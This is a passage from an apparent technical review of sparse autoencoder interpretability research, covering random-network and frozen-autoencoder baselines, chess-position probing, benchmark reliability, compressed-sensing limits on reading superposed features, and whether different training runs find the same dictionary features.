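Random layers may even add sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated sparse data and Gaussian noise, passed both through a random two-layer network, and trained autoencoders on the network's inputs and outputs. Before the network, the sparse data were much easier to reconstruct from a few latents than the noise was. Afterwards the difference nearly disappeared, which suggests that random layers make their outputs fairly sparse whatever the input. This weakens the evidence from Deng and colleagues, because their Gaussian noise had not passed through a network. BERT's layers might have looked sparse without any training, so a BERT with random weights would have been a better comparison.

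However, the average score does not reflect a difference in what the latents respond to. For each latent, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of its activity over distinct tokens, which is zero when the latent responds to only one token. This entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random models. Latents in random models that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The trained model had some latents that responded to many tokens and matched their descriptions well, as one would expect if training had built concepts out of words. Heap and colleagues treat the entropy as a rough proxy for abstraction, and explicitly do not claim that autoencoders miss what a trained model has learned.

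The trained model may also use the simple latents. Its predictions depend on the current word, so a direction for "papers" could be very important to them, even though an untrained model has one too. A model can still represent structure that comes from the data. The random transformer shows only that finding such a latent is not evidence that the model uses it.

### A test with chess positions

A better test would use properties that are hard to infer from individual tokens. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found such properties in board games. One of their models learned chess from 16 million games, written as lists of moves without board positions. The researchers could compute the position after each move and check whether latents tracked any of 768 facts such as "there is a white knight on f3".

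They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the average, over all the facts, of the F1 score of the latent that best detects each fact. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a fact with at least 95 per cent precision, then used those latents to fill in the boards of 1,000 other games.

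Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries for the trained chess model scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on board reconstruction. Dictionaries for a random model of the same architecture scored 0.11 and 0.01. The autoencoders therefore found something the model had learned, which a random network lacks. They also missed a good deal, since linear classifiers trained on labelled positions scored 0.98 on both measures.

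Even when the board is known, a dictionary's score depends on which facts about the board are scored. At layer 1, where classifiers find little information about the board, dictionaries reached 0.52 on board reconstruction. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces on their starting squares. Many pieces stay on those squares for much of a game, so a dictionary can score well without following the moves if they are included.

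### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent adds a fixed random direction to the reconstruction, while the encoder trains normally.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent takes its inner product with a fixed random direction, and only its threshold and the decoder train.
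- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 times as many latents as dimensions. The table shows averages over three runs of BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that picks the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. About 160 latents were active per token.

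| | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing picks the latents that best separate two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately a classifier can label texts from those latents alone. Causal editing copies selected latent values from one subject to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

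Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 latents from each autoencoder and predict which passages would activate them. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. About 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, although its directions were random.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. However, no single baseline achieves all three scores. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing.

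The gaps also look smaller than they are because the baseline for both scores is about 0.5. Guessing gets half the probing labels right, and an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 because it fails on the target fact but preserves all the others. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is nearly nine-tenths of the trained autoencoder's on probing, but only a quarter on editing. Across all the comparisons Korznikov and colleagues tested, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. At the other two sites, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so similar scores there are uninformative.

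Probing uses only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, so an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn to detect sentiment. Freezing the encoder is a more relevant control for probing, and it removes more than a third of the advantage over guessing.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A latent that starts at a random direction r, perpendicular to a feature direction f, can end at

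0.8 r + 0.6 f,

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent does not need to reach it exactly to carry information about it. This reply goes only so far, though. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the possible overlap with f falls to 0.31, yet the autoencoder still scores 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

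A synthetic experiment in the same paper shows that a sparse code can fit well and still be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, activated about 20 at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 true directions, meaning that only three had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them from the same kind of data, so not all sparse methods fail in this way. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types of autoencoder 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common features. On Gemma, TopK had no such advantage, and its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one.

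### Scores that are too weak

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by Chanin, audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and advises against two of its metrics. Both use classifiers to select latents, delete those latents and measure how the classifiers' accuracy changes. Shi and colleagues describe a check of one of them, spurious correlation removal, on synthetic data. Chanin built an autoencoder from a quarter of the true directions, with exactly the right weights, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on this metric. On the other metric, targeted probe perturbation, autoencoders scored higher on a random transformer than on a trained one, although the random model's classifiers were much less accurate to begin with.

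In the audit, description scores had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8, too low to choose reliably between similar autoencoders from a single run. The best version of probing reached 5.4 to 6.6, but a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. On Chanin's synthetic data, the default probing test gave accuracies above 0.99 to dictionaries whose average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

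Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder does markedly worse than trained dictionaries on a stricter test of control. In one grammatical task for GPT-2, researchers edit a few latents and check whether the edit has the same effect as replacing the activation with one from a different prompt. Unlike a description score, this test measures how the model's output changes, and it limits how many latents researchers may edit.

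### Reading and writing

A latent reads a feature if its encoder activates it when the feature is present. It writes the feature if forcing it on, which adds its decoder direction, changes the output as though the feature were present. Researchers who know the true features usually look for the decoder direction closest to each one, so they don't check whether the latent reads anything.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested the two separately in a small network like those of Elhage and colleagues. The network had 8 dimensions and 32 features of decreasing importance. Training dropped the ten least important features and kept the other 22. Bal then trained two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13.

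To test reading, Bal presented one feature at a time, set the matching latent to zero, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the others. To test writing, Bal started with the feature absent and forced the latent on. In the good autoencoder, all 22 features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90. Setting the matching latent to zero typically changed that feature's output more than 100 times as much as the others. But for two features, the latent stayed inactive in all 500 samples that contained the feature, even though the cosine was above 0.999. In the poor autoencoder, 18 features met the 0.90 threshold, and three of their latents were never active.

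These rates, 9 and 17 per cent, are lower than the 77 per cent in the paper's abstract. The 77 per cent figure comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder, in which 17 of 22 matched latents were never active. The abstract describes this figure as a share of the features that passed the threshold, but Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed.

The failures at near-perfect cosines came from features that the network had stored in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 were one such pair, and the autoencoder had a latent along the direction of feature 1. Bal ignored signs when matching, so the same latent also matched feature 8, with a cosine of 0.9997. It was active on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8, because the encoder's ReLU removes negative values. Yet when Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs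 changed. The latent therefore can't be used to detect feature 8, but it can easily be used to add it.

A better matching rule would remove much of this. An autoencoder never uses negative weights, so it could not use a latent that points the wrong way, and matching by signed cosine would exclude it. Bal also tested only the closest latent for each feature. Another of the 128 latents, slightly less well aligned but pointing the right way, might have detected feature 8 correctly. The audit still shows that a decoder direction cannot establish what a latent detects, and that counting how often the latent is active on known examples is an easy way to find out.

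Bal applied the same procedure to a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. The feature directions in real models are unknown, so Bal had to estimate each one from the difference between the average activations for positive and negative prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those seven latents was never active on its concept. With so few cases, the true rate of such inactive latents could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 60 per cent.

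The reading and writing tests still concern the autoencoder as much as the model. Latents belong to the autoencoder, so a latent that reads a feature perfectly shows only that the information is in the activation. Writing is evidence that later layers respond to a direction, but they might not rely on it in ordinary use. The closest test of whether the model uses a direction is to remove the latent's contribution on inputs where it is naturally active and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the latent's description predicts.

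### What would refute the sceptic

The chess results contradict the broadest version of the sceptical view, that autoencoders find only what the tokens or the architecture supply. Testing the narrower claim, that the model does not use what they find, requires a different experiment. Researchers would first sample latents at random, because carefully chosen ones, such as the latent for Arabic script, show only that some latents work. They would write down in advance how each latent should affect the output, paying particular attention to latents that respond to many different tokens. They would then remove each latent's contribution where it is naturally active, and do the same with latents from frozen autoencoders and with random directions distributed like the activations, keeping all the removed contributions equally large.

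If the trained latents changed the predicted outputs and little else, while the controls did not, the sceptic could no longer attribute the features to the method. The grammatical task in GPT-2 comes closest to this, but it covers one narrow behaviour whose relevant properties researchers knew beforehand. The J-lens avoids part of the problem because its vectors come from the model's own derivatives, but researchers still set the limit on how many can be active.

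A separate test of sparsity could compare a sparse description with a dense one, such as principal components, that uses the same amount of information per activation. Researchers would measure how well each predicts the effects of interventions on new inputs. If the dense description did equally well, the sceptic would have a strong case, even if every sparse latent had a clear meaning.

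## When the active features can be recovered from one activation

Suppose a model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions, and we know every direction. We would still have to work out which few features are active from a single activation. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which an activation can be written as a sparse sum in only one way, and stricter conditions under which a fast method finds that sum. A network layer is more limited than these methods, because each of its neurons takes only one inner product with the activation. The number of dimensions a layer needs to read the features depends mostly on whether it has to work for every possible combination of features or only for nearly all of them.

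### When there is only one sparse explanation

The spark of a frame is the size of its smallest linearly dependent subset. If 2k is below the spark, no activation has two different explanations that each use k features or fewer. If an activation had two such explanations, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. Those directions would then be linearly dependent, so the spark would be 2k or less.

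Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, point out that small dependent sets of directions cause failures. If a weighted sum of a few directions is zero, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two sparse explanations of the same vector.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. The pentagon, in two dimensions, reaches this maximum with a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a spark of 4,097 with probability 1, so sparse explanations are unique for up to 2,048 active features. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks*, a biology paper, calls it reasonable to assume that any 2k directions are linearly independent when there are at least 2k dimensions.

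This guarantee is weak in practice because the spark depends only on exact linear dependence. Two directions a thousandth of a degree apart are linearly independent, but a little noise makes them impossible to tell apart. A single pair of exactly opposite directions also lowers the spark of the whole frame to 2, which removes the guarantee even for one active feature. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored many features in such pairs. If weights can't be negative, a single active feature can be told apart from its opposite, but equal amounts of both still cancel to zero.

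Coherence, written μ, is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit vectors in the frame, and a sparse explanation is unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

To see why, suppose that a sum of s directions with nonzero weights is zero, and let c be the weight with the largest absolute value. In the inner product of this sum with c's direction, that direction contributes c, and the other s − 1 directions together contribute at most (s − 1)μ|c| in absolute value. They can cancel c only if (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, so the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, and the condition on k follows.

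There is a limit to how small μ can be. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the Welch bound, which says that for m vectors in d dimensions

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0156, so coherence cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 32 active features. If the directions are random, the largest overlap among their roughly 500 billion pairs is typically about 0.11, which guarantees uniqueness for only about five active features. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the guarantee covers at most about √d/2 active features. Doubling this limit takes four times as many dimensions.

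Coherence only considers pairs of directions. The restricted isometry property, which Candes and Tao introduced, considers larger groups. A frame has this property at order s, with distortion δ, if for any s of its directions and any weights

(1 − δ)(c1² + … + cs²) ≤ ‖c1 f1 + … + cs fs‖² ≤ (1 + δ)(c1² + … + cs²).

If the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the middle expression equals the sum of the squared weights by Pythagoras' theorem, and δ is zero. A small δ therefore means that every small subset of the frame is nearly orthogonal, although the whole frame cannot be, since it has more vectors than dimensions.

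If the property holds at order 2k with δ below 1, any 2k directions are independent, so sparse explanations are unique. The property also guarantees a margin between the activations that different explanations produce, which the spark does not. If the weights in two explanations differ by a vector of length r, the activations differ by at least √(1 − δ) r, so a small amount of noise cannot make very different explanations look the same. Nobody can check the property directly on a large frame, because with a million directions and k = 25, there are about 10²³⁵ subsets of 50 directions to examine. Mathematicians instead prove that random frames have the property with high probability.

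### Minimising the sum of absolute weights

Even if an activation has only one sparse explanation, we still need a way to find it. Finding the sparsest explanation is NP-hard in general, and Candes and Tao knew of no method that avoids trying essentially every subset of features. The usual alternative is to find, among the weights z that reproduce the activation exactly, those with the smallest sum |z1| + … + |zm|. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

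Levine states the modern guarantee, which he credits to Candès. If the restricted isometry property holds at order 2k with δ below 1/√2, or about 0.71, the weights with the smallest sum are the true ones. The sharp constant 1/√2 is due to Cai and Zhang. A random frame satisfies this condition with high probability once d is larger than a constant times k log(m/k). The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to k, rather than to k² as under the coherence condition.

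It may seem surprising that minimising a sum should pick out the smallest set. The proof by Candes and Tao relies on a test vector. Let c be the true weights. Suppose there is a vector w whose inner product with each active direction is 1 or −1, matching the sign of that direction's weight, and whose inner product with every inactive direction lies strictly between −1 and 1. For any other weights z that produce the same activation y,

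Σ|z_j| ≥ Σ z_j⟨w, f_j⟩ = ⟨w, y⟩ = Σ c_j⟨w, f_j⟩ = Σ|c_j|.

So no alternative has a smaller sum. An alternative z with an equal sum can use only the active directions, and if these are independent, z must equal c. Most of the proof shows that such a w exists when small subsets of the directions are nearly orthogonal.

If weights cannot be negative, the inner products with inactive directions only need to be below 1. In the pentagon, the w for f1 and f2 has an inner product of −1.24 with f4, which is why recovery there needed the sign constraint.

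To correct errors in transmitted messages, Candes and Tao multiply the received signal by a matrix that turns every valid message into zero. This leaves a sparse sum of the matrix's columns, weighted by the errors. For random matrices with twice as many columns as dimensions, their theorem guarantees recovery when at most 0.023 per cent of positions have errors. In their experiments, the linear program recovered the message exactly with errors in up to about 17 per cent of positions. They call their bounds overly pessimistic, and the gap is a reason not to assume that recovery fails as soon as a guarantee no longer applies.

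### Reading every feature with one inner product

A neuron does not solve a linear program. It takes the inner product of the activation with its own weight vector, adds a bias and applies a simple function. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng ask how many dimensions are needed if a single inner product has to be enough. They give each feature i a representation vector a_i, which the model adds to the activation, and a probe vector b_i, which reads the feature back. They require

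|⟨b_i, y⟩ − z_i| < ε

for every feature i and every activation y = z1 a1 + … + zm am that has at most k non-zero weights, each between −1 and 1.

Results on minimising the sum of weights show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of m, if any decoding method is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that decoding with inner products alone needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough. The number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions in both cases, but for a given number of dimensions, inner products alone allow fewer features to be active at once.

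The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses the same vector for writing and reading each feature. These vectors are the columns of a d-by-m matrix whose entries are randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, so each has unit length. The inner product of two columns is then an average of d random signs, and the chance that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs of columns, so once d is larger than about 4 ln m/μ², some matrix of this kind has no pair whose inner product exceeds μ in absolute value. In that matrix, k active features shift any reading by less than kμ. Choosing μ = ε/k keeps the shift below ε and requires about 4k² ln m/ε² dimensions. The k² factor arises because the bound allows for all k overlaps shifting the reading in the same direction.

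The proof that roughly k² dimensions are necessary must cover every choice of vectors. Garg and colleagues arrange the inner products ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ between probes and feature vectors in an m-by-m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to read its own feature. Its rank is at most d, because the vectors have d dimensions. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If no off-diagonal entry among n features exceeds ε/k, the rank must be at least of order (k²/log k) log n. So if d is below this bound, every group of n features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k.

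One such pair is harmless, since a shift of ε/k is well within the tolerance. But if every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair, there are so many pairs that some probe must react this strongly to at least 2k other features. This follows from Turán's theorem, which limits how many links a network can have without containing a fully linked group of a given size. At least k of those 2k features shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input that activates k of these features and no others produces an error larger than ε.

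Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the lower bound. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if a neuron can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, its inner product alone can too. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for features that are either on or off, provided k is below √m.

This requirement is stricter than what a single layer needs. A layer with 16,000 neurons computes 16,000 inner products, so it cannot extract a million features separately. Garg and colleagues infer that layers must do more than extract individual features. For example, a layer might compute a combination of features without computing each feature's value.

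### Why the two vectors can differ

A feature's probe vector can point in a different direction from its representation vector. Suppose a model represents "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions have a cosine of 0.6, so when both features have weight 1, reading "cat" along its own direction gives 1.6. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the "happy" direction, so it measures only "cat" and gives exactly 1. The probe (0, 1.25) measures only "happy".

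In general, what matters is that each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors can overlap heavily with one another. Garg and colleagues build an extreme example from nearly perpendicular unit vectors c_1, …, c_m, a* and b*:

a_i = c_i + λa*  and  b_i = c_i + λb*.

The representation vectors all share a large component along a*, and the probes all share one along b*. Because a* and b* are nearly perpendicular, these shared components contribute almost nothing to any reading. With λ = 3, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes, but a feature's representation vector and its probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. Every feature is still readable, but this requires more dimensions.

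Such arrangements need long vectors, in this case about 3.2 times as long as the c_i. Garg and colleagues prove that if no vector is longer than 1, each probe must nearly coincide with its representation vector as ε shrinks. Long probes also amplify noise, which is a practical disadvantage of the extreme cases.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder often assign different directions to the same latent, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's true direction. This result suggests that a feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading, in which case the difference alone doesn't show that the autoencoder has failed. For the same reason, high coherence among decoder directions doesn't prove that a later layer would struggle to read the features.

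### When the active set does not depend on the directions

The k² bound covers every active set, including the one that someone would choose after studying the directions in order to cause as much interference as possible. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. He fixes the active set first and then draws unit directions at random, uniformly and independently. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − p, provided that

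d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p).

For a fixed ε and p, this grows as k log m.

The error in the reading of feature i is the sum of x_j⟨f_i, f_j⟩ over the other active features, where x_j is a weight of at most 1 in absolute value. The inner products are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/d, so the sum has variance at most k/d. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the typical error grows with √k, while the worst-case error grows with k. The probability that a given reading is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)), and summing this over all m features gives the bound.

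The two results do not conflict, because Garg and colleagues require one frame that works for every active set, while Vompa requires only that a set chosen without looking at the frame will probably work. With m features, there are roughly (em/k)^k active sets of size k, where e is 2.718. To make sure that none of them fails, we would have to make p smaller than one divided by this number. The logarithm in Vompa's formula would then grow from about ln m to about k ln(em/k), and the extra factor of k would turn his k into k².

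In a trained network, the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. If the active sets are independent of how the directions are arranged, we expect at most a fraction p of inputs to cause an error of ε or more. Some combinations of active features still fail, but they rarely occur.

Vompa also simulated the process, with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, the simulated failure rate closely matched an estimate from the tail of a normal distribution.

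### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

A calculation original to this report shows how much the choice of guarantee matters. It assumes a million random unit directions in 4,096 dimensions and k active features, each with a weight of 1. The inner product of two directions is typically about 1/64, so the typical interference in the reading of an inactive feature is √(k/4096). The largest interference among a million inactive features is about √(2 ln 10⁶), or 5.3, times the typical value. This standard estimate is slightly high, since the multiple is usually closer to 4.9, but the difference does not affect the conclusions.

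| | k = 4 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical interference | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Largest among the inactive features | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Dimensions that guarantee errors below 0.5 for every active set | 3,500 | 138,000 | 2.2 million |
| Dimensions that guarantee them for one fixed set, with 99% probability | 610 | 3,800 | 15,300 |

With 25 active features, a threshold of 0.5 finds exactly the active features, because the highest inactive reading is about 0.41 and the lowest active reading is usually about 0.85. With 100 active features, the same threshold wrongly includes about 700 inactive features. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because the lowest active readings are only about 0.6. The threshold of 0.5 stops being reliable at around 40 active features.

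The worst-case formula guarantees an error below 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions for only about four active features. For k = 100 active features, it requires more dimensions than there are features, which is useless because a million dimensions would be enough to give each feature its own. The guarantee at 4,096 dimensions is low partly because some sets of active features do cause large errors. If the eight features that overlap most with a typical inactive feature are active, the inactive feature's reading rises to about 0.56. If the 25 that overlap most are active, it rises to about 1.7. But a random set of 25 produces a false reading above 0.5 on only about one input in 13,000.

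A non-linear method might still succeed with 100 active features. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the expression k ln(m/k) is about 920, well below 4,096. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that 4,096 dimensions are enough, because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified.

### Where real activations differ

Correlation between features is probably the most serious departure from these assumptions. In the calculation, interference stays small because the overlaps are as likely to be negative as positive. If related features have similar directions and tend to be active together, their overlaps add up. Suppose an absent feature has an average overlap of 0.02 with 25 active ones. That is barely more than the typical size of a random overlap, but the total is 25 × 0.02 = 0.5, enough to reach the threshold. A well-chosen probe could cancel some of this interference, as in the example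 with a* and b*, but reading along the feature's own direction would not.

The interference can also help, as "December" helped with "Christmas" in the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues. One of these networks reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only active word, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages containing it.

This makes identification harder, because a moderate reading could come from the word itself or from its context. Such a network could make errors on unusual combinations. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where what usually accompanies "Christmas" is missing.

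Real features also have unequal weights, and interference depends on the sum of their squares. One feature with a weight of 10 causes as much typical interference as 100 features with a weight of 1. Weak features are the hardest to detect. In the example with 25 active features of weight 1, an additional feature with a weight of 0.3 would have a reading of about 0.3, which is lower than the highest reading among the inactive features, so any threshold that included it would also include inactive features. Vompa's guarantee for finding the active set therefore requires the smallest active weight to exceed the combined errors on active and inactive features.

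Noise uses up part of the same tolerance. The fitted scaling law for GPT-4 suggests that a dictionary leaves a fifth of an activation's variance unexplained. If so, and if the unexplained part points in random directions, the highest inactive reading at k = 25 rises from 0.41 to about 0.46. A threshold of 0.5 would still work, but with little margin. Structured noise could be much worse. If most of the unexplained part lay along a few directions, every feature near those directions would get a false reading.

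The calculation also assumes random directions, but trained directions are not random. Training could arrange them better than chance, by giving features that often occur together less overlap, or worse, by letting related features share a direction. Recovery in a real model could therefore be easier or harder than the calculation suggests.

### Non-linear recovery in practice

Vompa argues that an ordinary sparse autoencoder can miss features that a non-linear method would find, because its encoder also computes only one inner product per latent. Several transformer layers together can in principle carry out an iterative recovery method, so a model might pack its features too densely for an ordinary autoencoder to recover them.

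Vompa tested two iterative encoders. His own design, IHT-SAE, starts with a standard TopK estimate and reconstructs the activation. It then uses the remaining error to correct all the latents at once, keeps the k largest, and repeats. The other encoder adds latents one at a time using matching pursuit, a simpler method related to gradient pursuit.

He trained both with k = 32 on the image model CLIP and the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. The last column shows how much the language model's prediction loss rose from its original 1.98 when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

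| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Variance explained, Qwen3-4B | Increase in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 99.9% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 corrections | 75.8% | 99.9% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 99.9% | 0.041 |

On the image model, both non-linear methods explained more of the variance. On the language model, matching pursuit cut the damage to predictions by more than half, but repeated correction increased it. Vompa attributes this to Qwen's weights. A few are enormous and the rest fall off steeply, so subtracting the largest before looking for the others helps. Those few enormous weights probably also explain why every method appears to capture 99.9 per cent of the variance.

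The benefit of matching pursuit is weak evidence that language models store features too densely to be read linearly, because unequal weights could produce the same benefit without dense storage. The autoencoders were also small, with four times as many latents as dimensions, and they trained for only 10,000 steps on simple children's stories. Vompa says it is unknown how much language models use linear accessibility.

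The uniqueness conditions give little assurance that a decomposition into J-lens vectors is the only one possible. Vectors for closely related tokens, such as "spider" and "spiders", are likely to point in similar directions. If even one pair had a cosine of 0.9, the coherence condition would guarantee uniqueness only for decompositions with one active vector, while the decompositions typically use about 25. The restricted isometry condition would also fail, because its distortion at order 2 equals the coherence, and 0.9 is already above the limit of 0.71. An individual activation may still have only one decomposition into 25 vectors, but these theorems cannot establish that.

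Recovering a group of related tokens is easier than recovering the exact tokens. Replacing "spider" with "spiders" in the sum would barely change the activation, but replacing it with "rugby" would change it a lot.

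## Whether training finds the same features twice

The recovery theorems assume a known frame, but researchers studying a language model must first learn the frame from its activations. Two dictionaries can then fit the same activations equally well but contain different features.

Some differences between training runs don't matter. Reordering the features changes nothing, and neither does doubling a direction and halving its weights, or reversing a direction along with the signs of its weights. The data can therefore determine the directions at best up to order, scale and sign. Sparse autoencoders usually fix the scale by giving every decoder direction length 1, and non-negative weights fix the sign.

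### When the data allow only one dictionary

Suppose features have directions in three dimensions and exactly two are active at a time. Activations with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, and activations with features 1 and 3 active lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1. With enough activations, we could find all the planes and intersect them to find the feature directions. More generally, we can isolate a feature if two active sets share only that feature.

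Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved an early uniqueness theorem of this kind in 2006. It requires each activation to have only one sparse explanation, which holds when 2k is below the spark, and it requires several examples of every possible set of k features, with weights that vary enough to span all k dimensions. Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright (2012) treated the easier case with no more directions than dimensions. In that case, roughly d log d activations are enough to determine the directions if the active sets are random.

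Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a later theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer for the case where features outnumber dimensions. It guarantees that some collection of

k · (number of possible active sets)²

activations determines the dictionary. With 16 features and k = 3 there are 560 possible active sets, so the collection has 940,800 activations. With 16,384 features and k = 64 there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible active sets, and no corpus could cover them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the argument about planes uses only a few active sets per feature. But it cannot do without variety in those sets.

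Two features that always occur together show why. Let every activation that contains either one be a f1 + b f2, with both weights positive. The same plane appears every time, and no other plane cuts it along f1 alone. Now take a different pair of directions,

g1 = f1 − 0.5 f2  and  g2 = f2 − 0.5 f1.

The directions g1 = f1 − 0.5 f2 and g2 = f2 − 0.5 f1 can replace f1 and f2 whenever both features are active. For any positive a and b, a f1 + b f2 equals c1 g1 + c2 g2, where c1 = (a + 0.5b)/0.75 and c2 = (b + 0.5a)/0.75. Both new weights are positive, and two directions are still active. For a = b = 1, both new weights are 2. Replacing 0.5 with any other number t between 0 and 1, and 0.75 with 1 − t², gives another valid pair, so even unlimited data of this kind would leave infinitely many candidates.

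A penalty on the sum of the weights favors some pairs over others, but not according to which pair is true. Suppose f1 and f2 are perpendicular and always have equal weights. When both weights are 1, the true pair has a total weight of 2, while a single latent pointing along f1 + f2 needs a weight of only 1.41. The penalty therefore merges the two features. In theory, a few inputs with only one of the features would distinguish the true pair, but inputs that rare contribute only a tiny share of the training loss.

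### What changes with the random seed

Training starts from random weights, which may affect the features it finds. To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders from different starting weights on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

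Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between training runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although its closest partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. The model may have far more features than an autoencoder has latents, with each run finding a different selection of real ones. Random selection cannot be the whole explanation, because larger dictionaries should then overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. Small dictionaries may overlap more because they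 all learn the most common features.

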